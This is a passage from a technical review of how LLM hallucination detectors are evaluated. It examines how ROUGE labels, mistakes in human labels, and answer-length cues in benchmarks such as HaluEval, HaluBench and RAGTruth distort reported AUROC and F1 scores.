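With GPT-4o, this system had an F1 for false claims of 0.62, 0.68 and 0.76 on three datasets, compared with 0.53, 0.65 and 0.68 for SAFE and 0.58, 0.63 and 0.66 for FIRE, which uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to search. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, FIRE was slightly ahead on the first dataset. Wang and colleagues changed the search procedure as well as the trigger, so the comparison with FIRE doesn't show that their trigger is better. They tested on fixed claims instead of a model's fresh answers. A user who sees only the model's text could compute the consistency signal but not the certainty signal.

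## Audits of the labels that decide what counts as a hallucination

Two audits from 2025 measured how much bad labels had distorted earlier results. One relabelled short answers and rescored the same monitors. The other searched for mistakes in the human labels that researchers use to rank document checkers.

### How word overlap labels an answer

Many tests of score-based monitors label answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, skipping any words in between. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Testers usually compute the F1 score and label every answer that scores below a threshold, often 0.3, as a hallucination.

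Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give the example of a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It replied with a 12-word sentence naming Jane Austen and the year 1813. The reference is just "1813", so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15. ROUGE labels this correct answer a hallucination. Whenever an answer contains the whole reference,

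F1 = 2r / (n + r)

where r is the number of words in the reference and n the number in the answer. With a threshold of 0.3 and a one-word reference, a correct answer fails if it has more than five words. With a two-word reference, the limit is 11.

Wrong answers can also pass as correct. For example, "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" because half the words match. But Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE's most frequent error was penalizing answers for their length.

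ROUGE's labels depend heavily on how a model phrases its answers. Janiak and colleagues told Mistral-7B to answer NQ-Open questions "as briefly as possible", an instruction it often ignored. ROUGE labelled 7.8% of its answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini, acting as an LLM judge, labelled 39.0% correct. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, ROUGE labelled 20.9% correct and the judge 35.8%. With the same examples, the figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 28.1% and 29.2%. ROUGE's results were thus much closer to the judge's when the answers had the same format as the references.

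### The same monitors under two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues used 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, whose questions are based on passages that the models were not given. Each of the two models answered every question once at a temperature of 0.1, and ROUGE and the judge labelled those answers. Each model also generated ten more answers per question at a temperature of 1.0 for the monitors that compare samples.

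The table gives AUROC averaged over the three sets, for prompts without examples. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet are white-box scores that measure how varied a model's internal states are. The last two rows use only the length of the answers.

| Risk score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
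| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Mean length of the samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

The problem is clearest in the ROUGE columns, where, on both models, answer length has a higher average AUROC than any of the six monitors. Scoring monitors against ROUGE labels therefore mostly measures answer length.

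Changing the labels also changed which monitor scored highest. Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of the six monitors in only one of the six combinations of model and question set with ROUGE labels, but in all six with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues had adapted eRank as a new hallucination score that looked promising with ROUGE labels, and they cite it as an example of how bad labels can mislead developers.

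The paper's results are more mixed than the steep drops "across all methods" mentioned in its conclusion. On Llama, three of the six monitors averaged higher under the judge, some only slightly. Most of the large drops were on Mistral, where ROUGE and the judge disagreed most about which answers were correct.

### The drop of 45.9%

Janiak and colleagues report performance drops of up to 45.9% in their abstract. The 45.9% figure comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 under ROUGE to 0.584 under the judge. That drop of 0.268 is 31% of the ROUGE figure, but they divided it by the judge figure to get 45.9%. Elsewhere in the paper they divide by the ROUGE figure, so eRank's average drop on Llama appears as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another.

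Neither percentage describes the change in AUROC well, because random guessing scores 0.5 rather than 0. Perplexity's apparent advantage over chance fell by about three-quarters.

The 0.852 may not have been a good result in the first place. The paper also reports an AUPRC of 0.664 for perplexity on the same answers, 92% of which ROUGE labelled hallucinations. If hallucinations were the class to detect, even the worst possible ranking, with every correct answer ahead of every hallucination, would have an AUPRC of about 0.78. A value of 0.664 is therefore possible only if correct answers were the class to detect. The most likely explanation is that the researchers reversed the score after it ranked answers backwards. This fits the fact that none of the paper's 216 AUROCs on the three question sets is below 0.50.

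A reversal would also explain Mistral's behaviour. Its longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (the correlation was −0.42), probably because words in a full sentence are easier to predict than a bare name. ROUGE labelled the long answers hallucinations, so low perplexity was associated with the hallucination label. A developer who used perplexity in the normal direction, with high values meaning high risk, would have measured an AUROC of about 0.15 under ROUGE and rejected the method. The largest drop in the paper would then be weak evidence of how much ROUGE had overstated perplexity's accuracy in normal use.

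The headline figure is for perplexity, which needs token probabilities, so it doesn't describe a black-box monitor. Semantic entropy, which has a text-only version, changed much less. Its average rose by 0.01 on Llama and fell by 0.07 on Mistral, and its largest drop on any one dataset was 0.107.

### How far to trust the judge

These comparisons rely on the judge being closer to the truth than ROUGE. To check this, Janiak and colleagues had three people assess each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open questions. The annotators agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.80).

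| Labeller | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE, threshold of 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

Only one plausible set of counts reproduces all these figures. In that set, people judged 70 answers to be hallucinations and 130 to be correct. The judge and ROUGE each caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations, but the judge also flagged 24 correct answers and ROUGE flagged 100. The August preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* describes ROUGE's precision as high, but its table shows that it is low.

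Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, to study ROUGE's failures, so the sample wasn't random. At least one of the two labellers must be wrong whenever they disagree, so both probably look less accurate here than they would on a random sample. The study is good evidence that the judge labels this model's answers better than ROUGE does, but it can't establish the judge's usual error rate. Still, the judge's precision of 0.74 means that about a quarter of the answers it labelled as hallucinations in this sample were correct, and Li and colleagues used the same judge model to label all of OpenHalDet.

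Janiak and colleagues also compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with those of the larger GPT-4.1. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.85 and 0.94 on the three question sets, but only 0.71 on TruthfulQA, which they dropped from the study. The high agreement is reassuring, though two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, which adds a different kind of error. When given example answers, Llama refused 924 of the SQuAD questions, and these refusals make up about 27% of the answers the judge labelled hallucinations in that test. If a model refuses a question every time it is asked, its samples all mean the same thing, so semantic entropy is low. The test would record a miss, although the model made nothing up.

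A second study, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025), compared seven labelling methods with human judgments on more question sets. It used four human judgments of each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B to questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The two methods that agreed best with people were a large Qwen model, used as a judge, and AlignScore. Next came ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in order. Recall ignores extra words, so it doesn't penalize long answers, but a model could score well by listing several possible answers.

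Much of the trouble with ROUGE comes from the fixed threshold. Santilli and colleagues found that earlier papers had used ROUGE thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, and that the best one varied with the task and how wordy the answers were. In tests without example answers, Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE's raw score ranked answers more consistently with the judge's labels than four other automatic measures did, including BERTScore. Its AUROC against those labels was 0.88 on Llama and 0.83 on Mistral. Replacing ROUGE with another similarity measure would therefore not have solved the problem.

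### Errors that labels and scores share

Using ROUGE as the label made several monitors look better, although a less accurate label might be expected to make every monitor look worse. Santilli and colleagues explain this result with a proof that distinguishes label errors unrelated to a monitor's score from errors that the label and the monitor share.

For unrelated errors, their result simplifies to

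measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

where p is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and q is the share of answers labelled hallucinations that really are. If both are 0.9, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.80 measures 0.74. Every monitor shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data, the ranking stays the same as long as p and q add up to more than 1.

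In the sample of 200 answers, the judge had p = 0.97 and q = 0.74, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.71. ROUGE had p = 0.91 and q = 0.40, which would reduce it to 0.59. The sample exaggerates both labellers' errors, but whatever the exact values, errors unrelated to a monitor's scores can't raise its AUROC. ROUGE gave Mistral's monitors higher average AUROCs than the more accurate judge did, so ROUGE's errors must be related to the monitors' scores.

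Answer length is the obvious link between the monitor's errors and ROUGE's. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the answer grows. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and 30 such tokens give 0.04. A monitor that treats low probability as a sign of hallucination will flag long answers, and ROUGE will label many of those same answers hallucinations, whether or not they are true. Each shared mistake then counts as a success for the monitor. A monitor that favoured long answers would look worse than it is under the same labels.

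Santilli and colleagues tested eight monitors on four models and four question sets, changing only the labels. Length-based scores were competitive with real monitors when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when LLM judges supplied the labels. The researchers suggest that length bias may explain why sequence probability ranked high in the 2023 LM-Polygraph paper.

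All eight monitors use token probabilities or internal states, so the study doesn't directly measure the bias in monitors that use only text. Those that compare sampled answers could still have some of this bias, because longer answers have more places to differ. In the tests by Janiak and colleagues, semantic entropy's correlation with length was 0.44 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral.

Using an LLM judge removes most of the length problem but may introduce other errors that the judge and the monitor share. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model judges the answers and forms part of the monitor, it may make the same mistake in both roles, and the monitor would then be scored as correct when it is wrong. They suggest that a judge and a monitor based on stated confidence could both be influenced by an answer's style or vocabulary. They recommend checking any judge against human labels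 before using it on a new task.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) addresses the same concern for answers based on retrieved documents. Its benchmark includes three extra sets of deliberately noisy labels, whose errors depend on the example rather than being spread at random. In its experiments, label noise hindered detection.

### Length as a monitor

Even with the judge's labels, Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones, so length also carries some real information about correctness. They tested three scores based on length alone: the length of the answer, the mean length of ten samples, and how much the samples vary in length.

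With example answers in the prompt, the mean length of the samples had an average AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Mean length beat semantic entropy on one of the six combinations of model and question set and tied on another. This is a poor result for semantic entropy, which needs an NLI model to compare meanings, and the paper concludes that length can match or exceed sophisticated monitors.

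That conclusion depends on the prompt. Without the examples, mean length scored 0.68 and 0.65, while semantic entropy scored 0.76 and 0.71. Semantic entropy scored higher on all six combinations, by 0.04 to 0.09. Mean length also needs the same ten samples as semantic entropy, so it saves only the comparison step. Using the length of a single answer takes no extra computation, but its average AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.69 in all four settings.

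In another experiment, Janiak and colleagues asked the same questions with four prompts that called for different amounts of detail. With the original prompt, which asked for brief answers, wrong answers had a mean length of 66 and correct ones 30. With a prompt for detailed and comprehensive answers, the means were 197.1 and 196.9. This suggests that length is a clue to errors when a model is asked for a brief answer but gives a long one, perhaps because it is unsure, but would be useless for an assistant that always writes a paragraph.

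Accuracy fell from 70% with the brief prompt to 60% with the detailed one. Length is a contributing cause of hallucination according to the paper's main text, but a consequence of other processes according to an appendix. A simpler possible explanation is that a longer answer contains more statements, any of which may lead the judge to mark the whole answer wrong.

Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, adding no information, to show how easily ROUGE can be manipulated. The table gives AUROC measured against ROUGE labels.

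| Question set | Original | One repetition | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Repeating a correct answer lowers its F1 and can make it lose the label "correct". Suppose the reference is "1813" and each repetition adds one copy of the answer. "1813" still passes after four repetitions, with an F1 of 0.33, but "In 1813" fails after two, when it has six words and an F1 of 0.29. As the copies accumulate, only the shortest answers keep the label "correct", so any score that follows length predicts the labels increasingly well.

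The paper doesn't name the monitor in this experiment. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's, but the SQuAD value doesn't match perplexity's 0.516 in the main results. The experiment convincingly shows that ROUGE labels can reward a change unrelated to truth. Since real models rarely repeat themselves five times, the experiment doesn't measure how much ROUGE inflated any published result.

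### Errors in human labels

Retrieval-based monitors are usually tested differently, against people's judgments of whether a document supports a claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) audited such labels in 14 datasets. Eleven came from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark on which MiniCheck's developers reported that their small checker matched GPT-4. The other three were SciFact, which contains scientific claims, and Hover and CoverBench, which require multi-step reasoning or reading tables.

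Seo and colleagues first used a language model to discard statements that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where "This" could refer to anything. They also removed claims that merely copied the document and balanced the labels, which left 1,749 items. Checking all of them by hand would have taken too long, at about four minutes per item for each annotator, so they narrowed the search in three steps:

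1. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every item and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of the items.
2. GPT-4o-mini assessed the explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Only items with an explanation that passed all three checks went forward, which left 344.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each remaining item with the model's explanation, and decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

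Seo and colleagues inspected 344 of the 1,749 items and concluded that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model had made a mistake on the other 68. Wrong and ambiguous labels made up 16% of all the items. The researchers warn against applying that percentage to the original datasets, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the data. Some errors probably remain among the 1,405 items they didn't inspect.

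Careful people can disagree about the ambiguous items. One document refers to a football club as "United" and the claim calls it the "Red Devils", so the verdict depends on whether a reader may use outside knowledge. In another kind of case, the document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000. The two annotators initially agreed on only 52% of the 344 items, and they had to review many of their disagreements to separate real ambiguity from carelessness.

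Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". At least a fifth of the claims originally labelled unsupported turned out to be supported or debatable. In one dataset of news summaries, the audit reduced the number of items labelled "unsupported" from 47 to 21. These errors are in the positive class, the claims a monitor is meant to flag. A monitor that correctly accepted a mislabelled claim was marked as having missed a hallucination, and one that wrongly rejected it got credit.

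### What correction did to the rankings

Seo and colleagues then compared nine checkers on the original labels and on a cleaned set of 1,590 items with corrected labels and no ambiguous cases. They left out the four models that had helped find the errors. The table gives macro F1, with ranks in brackets. The last column covers only the 159 ambiguous items, with their original labels.

| Checker | Original labels | Cleaned set | Ambiguous items |
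|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 8.2 |
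| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck's score went up, but it fell from second to fifth because every other checker improved more. Its exact rank means little, because it is half a point behind fourth place and level with sixth, and gaps that small are well within sampling error for a test of this size. The change relative to o1 is more substantial, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 behind.

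MiniCheck's fall also depends on the datasets that Seo and colleagues added. On the items from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck ranked second of the nine both before and after correction, with scores of 81.6 and 86.7. It was weak on CoverBench, where it scored 60.0 after correction, compared with 81.9 for o1. The original claim about MiniCheck was about LLM-AggreFact and an earlier, smaller version of the checker. The audit weakens that claim mainly by showing that LLM-AggreFact left out harder kinds of reasoning.

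Prompting matters about as much as the labels do. The language models in the table received instructions but no worked examples. Adding nine examples raised GPT-4o from 83.3 to 87.3 and Qwen2.5 32B from 81.2 to 83.9 on the cleaned set, and o1 reached 88.7, the highest score in the study. Developers who compare a specialized checker only with language models given little or no prompting will overestimate its advantage. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* also found that a basic LLM judge was competitive with popular monitors.

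### Whether the audit favoured language models

Seo and colleagues used language models to find the errors, then concluded that language models were better than the original labels had suggested. Leaving the four error-finding models out of the ranking only partly removes this circularity, because other language models have similar training and tend to make similar judgments. OpenAI, for example, made both o1 and o3-mini.

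The scores on the ambiguous items show how strong the selection was. Most of the language models scored around 10, while random guessing would have scored several times as high. Seo and colleagues call these results unintuitive and suggest that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. A more direct explanation is that an item could reach the annotators only if a language model had rejected its label, so the set consists of cases on which language models tend to disagree with the labels. Removing those cases was bound to raise the language models' scores. MiniCheck agreed with the original labels more often, so removing the cases could raise its score less.

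Some of that gain is deserved, because a checker should get credit for disagreeing with a wrong label, and the annotators did reject the model's reasoning in 68 of the 344 cases. But they read that reasoning before they decided, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The search was also one-sided, since nobody would have inspected an item where MiniCheck correctly rejected a label that all four language models accepted.

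o1's lead of 4.2 points is about 67 of the 1,590 items. Correcting a hidden label error on which MiniCheck was right and o1 wrong would narrow the lead by two items, so about 34 such errors, or 2.4% of the items nobody inspected, would erase it. Seo and colleagues write that preliminary experiments had found few remaining problems but give no count, and all the corrections would have to favour MiniCheck. The bias probably isn't large enough to explain o1's whole lead, but it could easily account for the half-point between fourth and fifth place.

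A fairer audit would also let MiniCheck flag suspicious items and include a random sample of items where every checker agreed with the label. The direction of the corrections needs the same caution, because without worked examples the language models labeled most of the ambiguous claims as supported. They were therefore more likely to flag a wrong "unsupported" label than a wrong "supported" one.

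### Which earlier results survive

Semantic entropy still predicts errors when the labels are better. With the judge's labels, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.85 in all 12 combinations of model, question set and prompt that Janiak and colleagues tested. The criticism of ROUGE doesn't apply to Farquhar and colleagues' *Nature* paper, OpenHalDet or UniFact, all of which used LLM judges.

Results are most open to doubt when they depend on ROUGE labels and the answers are much longer than the references. Kuhn and colleagues' AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy and Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's scores of around 0.95 on TriviaQA both depend on ROUGE labels. Those labels may have been reasonably accurate if the answers were only a few words long. Mislabeling is more likely in Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's test of Qwen3-4B, which gave long answers. Semantic entropy did poorly in that test, and some correct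 answers may have been labeled incorrect.

The audit is better evidence for large differences between document checkers than for the order of those with similar scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first and Llama 3.1 8B last with either set of labels, but most of the checkers in between were separated by a point or two, and some changed places.

Neither audit covers every type of black-box monitor. Janiak and colleagues didn't test SelfCheckGPT or stated confidence, and Seo and colleagues didn't test the search for evidence.

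## Tests for clues that give away the label

A monitor can score well on a benchmark without detecting hallucinations, even if every label is correct. Suppose a tester copies correct answers from a quiz book and asks a language model to write a false answer to each question. If the book's answers are mostly two words long and the model's are mostly six, a program that counts words will separate them. That program would be useless on a real assistant, where the same model writes both the true and the false answers.

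### How HaluEval and HaluBench got their false answers

HaluEval is the best-known benchmark of this type. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 examples each from question answering, dialogue and news summarization. For each question, they gave ChatGPT the background facts and the right answer and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT wrote two candidates, each from a different style of instruction, and picked the more convincing one. In one example, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70".

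The right answers to these questions come from an older dataset, HotpotQA, and the false ones from ChatGPT, so authorship alone could reveal the label. ChatGPT's instructions limited each false answer to about five words more than the right one. When the right answer is a name or a number, a false answer within that limit could still be noticeably longer.

HaluEval also has 5,000 answers that ChatGPT wrote freely. Three people labelled each answer, and 19.5% contained a hallucination. But the researchers had kept only the queries for which three ChatGPT answers were least alike. This leaves less variation for score-based monitors to use than an ordinary mix of queries would.

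*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced a later benchmark, HaluBench, with 15,000 examples from several real-world domains. They made hard-to-spot hallucinations by altering the meaning of answers that language models had written. The false version may keep most of the original wording, but the error was still introduced deliberately.

### A baseline that only compares words

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, May 2026) examines how much such clues had inflated reported accuracy. It covers 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six datasets, although only Llama-3.3-70B was tested with every method. In four of the datasets, the model reads a ready-made answer instead of writing one. The researchers class the other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as freely generated.

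Their control is a baseline that uses no information from inside the model. It represents each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the fabricated answer and the reference. The similarity is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. If all words had equal weight, "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" would have a similarity of 0.67, because they share two of their three words.

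The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for this baseline, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, and two white-box probes trained on labelled answers. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, uses changes between the model's layers, and SAPLMA uses a single layer.

| Dataset | Word similarity | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal cases | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
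| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | not applicable | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that benchmark construction explains much of the field's apparent progress. They put the baseline at about 0.50 where models answered freely, but their results don't support that figure. They report no baseline for RAGTruth, and the 0.77 for HaluBench is higher than the baselines for two of the datasets with ready-made answers. The way HaluBench's developers made its errors could explain its high baseline.

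They also report that the baseline explains 81% of the variation in the methods' scores on the four datasets with ready-made answers. This is hard to reconcile with the results, because the baseline has only one value per dataset, while the methods' scores on HaluEval alone range from 0.43 to 1.00. Other figures also conflict, such as DRIFT's score on MedHallu, which is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in the table used to verify high scores.

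SelfCheckGPT is the only one of the 22 methods that works from text alone. It was weak in every test, averaging 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.56 on HaluBench across all 12 models. The study has no result for semantic entropy as a text-only user would run it. The row labelled semantic entropy is for a white-box probe trained to predict it from the model's internal states, so the probe's scores of 0.50 to 0.62 don't show how well semantic entropy itself would have worked.

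### What a monitor sees when it has only one answer

The baseline needs the reference answer, which no monitor has once deployed. Someone who knows nothing about roads can reject the answer "U.S. Highway 70" if they see that the reference is "U.S. Highway 60", but the answer alone doesn't give them that clue.

The published formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, but AUROC needs a score for each answer. If the tester compared every correct answer with itself, each would get a similarity of 1, and any false answer with different wording would score lower. AUROC would then be close to 1 on every paired dataset, but it was 0.69 on TruthfulQA, so the baseline must have worked in some other way. With any method, a high AUROC shows that false answers differ from references, but not that a monitor could tell them apart when it sees one answer at a time.

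In HaluEval's main test, Li, Cheng and colleagues showed a model either the correct or the fabricated answer, chosen at random, and asked whether it contained a hallucination. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluEval as putting both answers in the same prompt, but the main test showed only one. ChatGPT was right on 62.59% of the questions and GPT-3 on 49.21%, where guessing would give 50%. The models did worse when Li, Cheng and colleagues added the correct answer for contrast. Models that had not been trained on HaluEval therefore gained little or nothing from any clue in its wording.

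SelfCheckGPT's score of 0.43 on HaluEval is consistent with this. The score is below chance, so the flaw can't have inflated it. SelfCheckGPT also never trains on the benchmark, so it can't learn how ChatGPT's false answers tend to look.

A trained monitor can learn such a clue, even if it sees one answer at a time. DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the researchers replaced HaluEval's ready-made answers with freely generated ones. Part of the drop may have occurred because the new errors were harder to detect, but a learned clue is a plausible cause of the rest. SAPLMA, which was also trained on labelled answers, scored only 0.54 on the ready-made ones, so training doesn't guarantee that a monitor will find the clue.

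A better control would be a classifier trained on the answers without the question or the reference. Any score above 0.5 on new examples would come from clues that a monitor could use. The length-based scores in the label audits are a simple version of this.

### Clues in freely written answers

Such clues also remain in freely generated responses. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses that six models from 2023 wrote from supplied documents. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described restaurants and nightlife venues from business data and reviews, and summarized news. Two people independently marked the unsupported parts of each response and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response had any. A detail missing from the source counted as a hallucination even if it might be true.

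The models made these errors without being asked to, but the error rates vary widely by model and task. OpenAI's two models hallucinated in 14% of their responses, compared with 58% for the four Llama and Mistral models. A program that recognized only whether an OpenAI model wrote a response would have an AUROC of 0.70 on the whole collection. Hallucinations appear in 69% of the venue descriptions and 29% of the other responses, so recognizing only the task would give an AUROC of 0.68. Ranking responses, without checking any claims, by how often the model that wrote them hallucinated on that task would give about 0.84.

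Testers can remove the author clue by using one model's responses at a time, and the task clue by reporting each task separately.

### The clash over RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but they also report 0.39 for PRISM, a trained probe, and 0.78 for a probe that measures how much internal activations vary among ten completions. They measured 0.54 for SelfCheckGPT (NLI), whereas Li and colleagues, in OpenHalDet, measured 0.71 for it on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 to 0.70 on three other models. The BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.70 on Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.54 on each of the other three.

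The two studies probably used different texts with different labels, although both used the name RAGTruth. The table compares the studies with the test that RAGTruth's developers ran.

| | Niu and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the responses | Six models from 2023 | Probably the same six models | The model under test |
| Who labelled them | People | People | GPT-4o-mini |
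| Extra samples | Three, from the model that wrote the response | Ten, apparently from Llama-3.3-70B | Five, from the model that wrote the response |
| SelfCheckGPT's result | F1 of 0.59 | AUROC of 0.54 | AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 (NLI) |

The entries for Hussain and Kantarcioglu are partly inferred. They say the responses came from a retrieval pipeline and were later labelled by human experts, and they credit the dataset to Niu and colleagues. Llama-3.3-70B is not among the six models whose responses those experts labelled, so it can't have written the responses in the test if the human labels belong to them.

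In that case, SelfCheckGPT compared one model's text with another model's samples, which are a poor guide to whether the first model was guessing. Results on TruthfulQA fit this explanation. Both studies tested SelfCheckGPT (NLI) on that dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and it scored 0.07 to 0.13 higher when the model had written the answers itself. The labels also differed between the studies, so who wrote the answers may not explain all of the difference.

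The mismatch can't fully explain the gap, because the trained probes use no samples and show an even larger one. SAPLMA scored 0.46 in one study and 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B in the other, and PRISM scored 0.39 and 0.80. Something about the responses, the labels or the training must have affected both kinds of monitor.

The human labels are at least partly predictable, since Llama-2-13B detected hallucinations with an F1 of 0.79 after Niu and colleagues trained it on their labelled responses. But they had about 15,000 training examples, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's 400 may have been too few. A worse possibility is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu had Llama-3.3-70B write new responses but scored them against labels for the old ones, though nothing in their paper establishes this. Such an error would push most methods towards chance, as in their results. The probe that reached 0.78 could still do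 well despite the error, because variation among completions depends on the prompt, and some prompts cause errors in many models.

Another possible cause is a low sampling temperature. An appendix to *PARALLAX* gives a temperature of 0 for all generation, which would leave SelfCheckGPT little variation to compare. But at least some of the samples must have varied, because the probe that measures variation could hardly have reached 0.78 on identical completions.

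OpenHalDet's higher scores may be inflated. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to accept an answer that agrees with a reference and reject one that introduces fabricated facts. This suits short answers, but it may be less strict than having people mark every unsupported detail in a paragraph. The mix of tasks may also differ. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their 500 responses as news and questions, and their split of 153 to 347 matches the hallucination rate for those tasks, so they probably left out the venue descriptions, which would remove the task clue. If OpenHalDet kept those descriptions, its monitors could score higher by using that clue.

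The developers' own test, which used human labels and samples from the model that wrote each response, suggests a value between the two. The published precision and recall limit how many test responses can have contained hallucinations, and they imply an overall balanced accuracy of at least 0.64 for SelfCheckGPT. By task, the minimum is 0.64 on questions, 0.57 on venue descriptions and 0.56 on news. SelfCheckGPT therefore does better than chance on freely written text, but its performance on summaries may be closer to the pessimistic result than to the optimistic one.

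The best-supported explanation is that the studies tested different data. It is unclear how much of SelfCheckGPT's gap comes from the labels, the source of the samples or a fault in the *PARALLAX* procedure.

### An experiment that would decide it

RAGTruth has 1,932 responses by Llama-2-7B to the questions and news tasks, and people found hallucinations in 49% of them. Anyone can still run that model, so a tester could draw ten samples per prompt from Llama-2-7B and ten from Llama-3.3-70B, at a temperature of 1.0, and run the same version of SelfCheckGPT with each set. GPT-4o-mini would label the responses a second time, without seeing the human labels. This would give four AUROCs for each task, one for each combination of sample source and label set.

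If AUROC falls when the samples come from Llama-3.3-70B, the mismatch between the model that wrote the responses and the model that produced the samples affects AUROC. If it falls when human labels replace GPT-4o-mini's, the automatic labels had made the test easier. If all four values are well above 0.54, the most likely cause is a fault in how *PARALLAX* paired responses, labels and samples. Training SAPLMA on 400 of the same responses, and then on 1,500, would show whether it failed because it had too little training data.

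The tester could repeat the comparison on a newer model without hiring annotators, because annotated responses from Llama-3-8B already exist. *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents, uses them in an extended RAGTruth test set.

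## Tests that separate repeated errors from unstable ones

When a model gives the same false answer every time, as it might with "Edinburgh" for Edith Pallow, a monitor that measures disagreement between answers gives it the lowest possible risk score, 0. Some correct answers score higher because the model's wording or recall is less consistent.

Suppose every repeated error scores 0, as does a share s of the correct answers. Ties count as half, so

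AUROC on repeated errors = s / 2

If 80% of correct answers never vary, the AUROC is 0.40. It can't exceed 0.50, however many samples the monitor draws.

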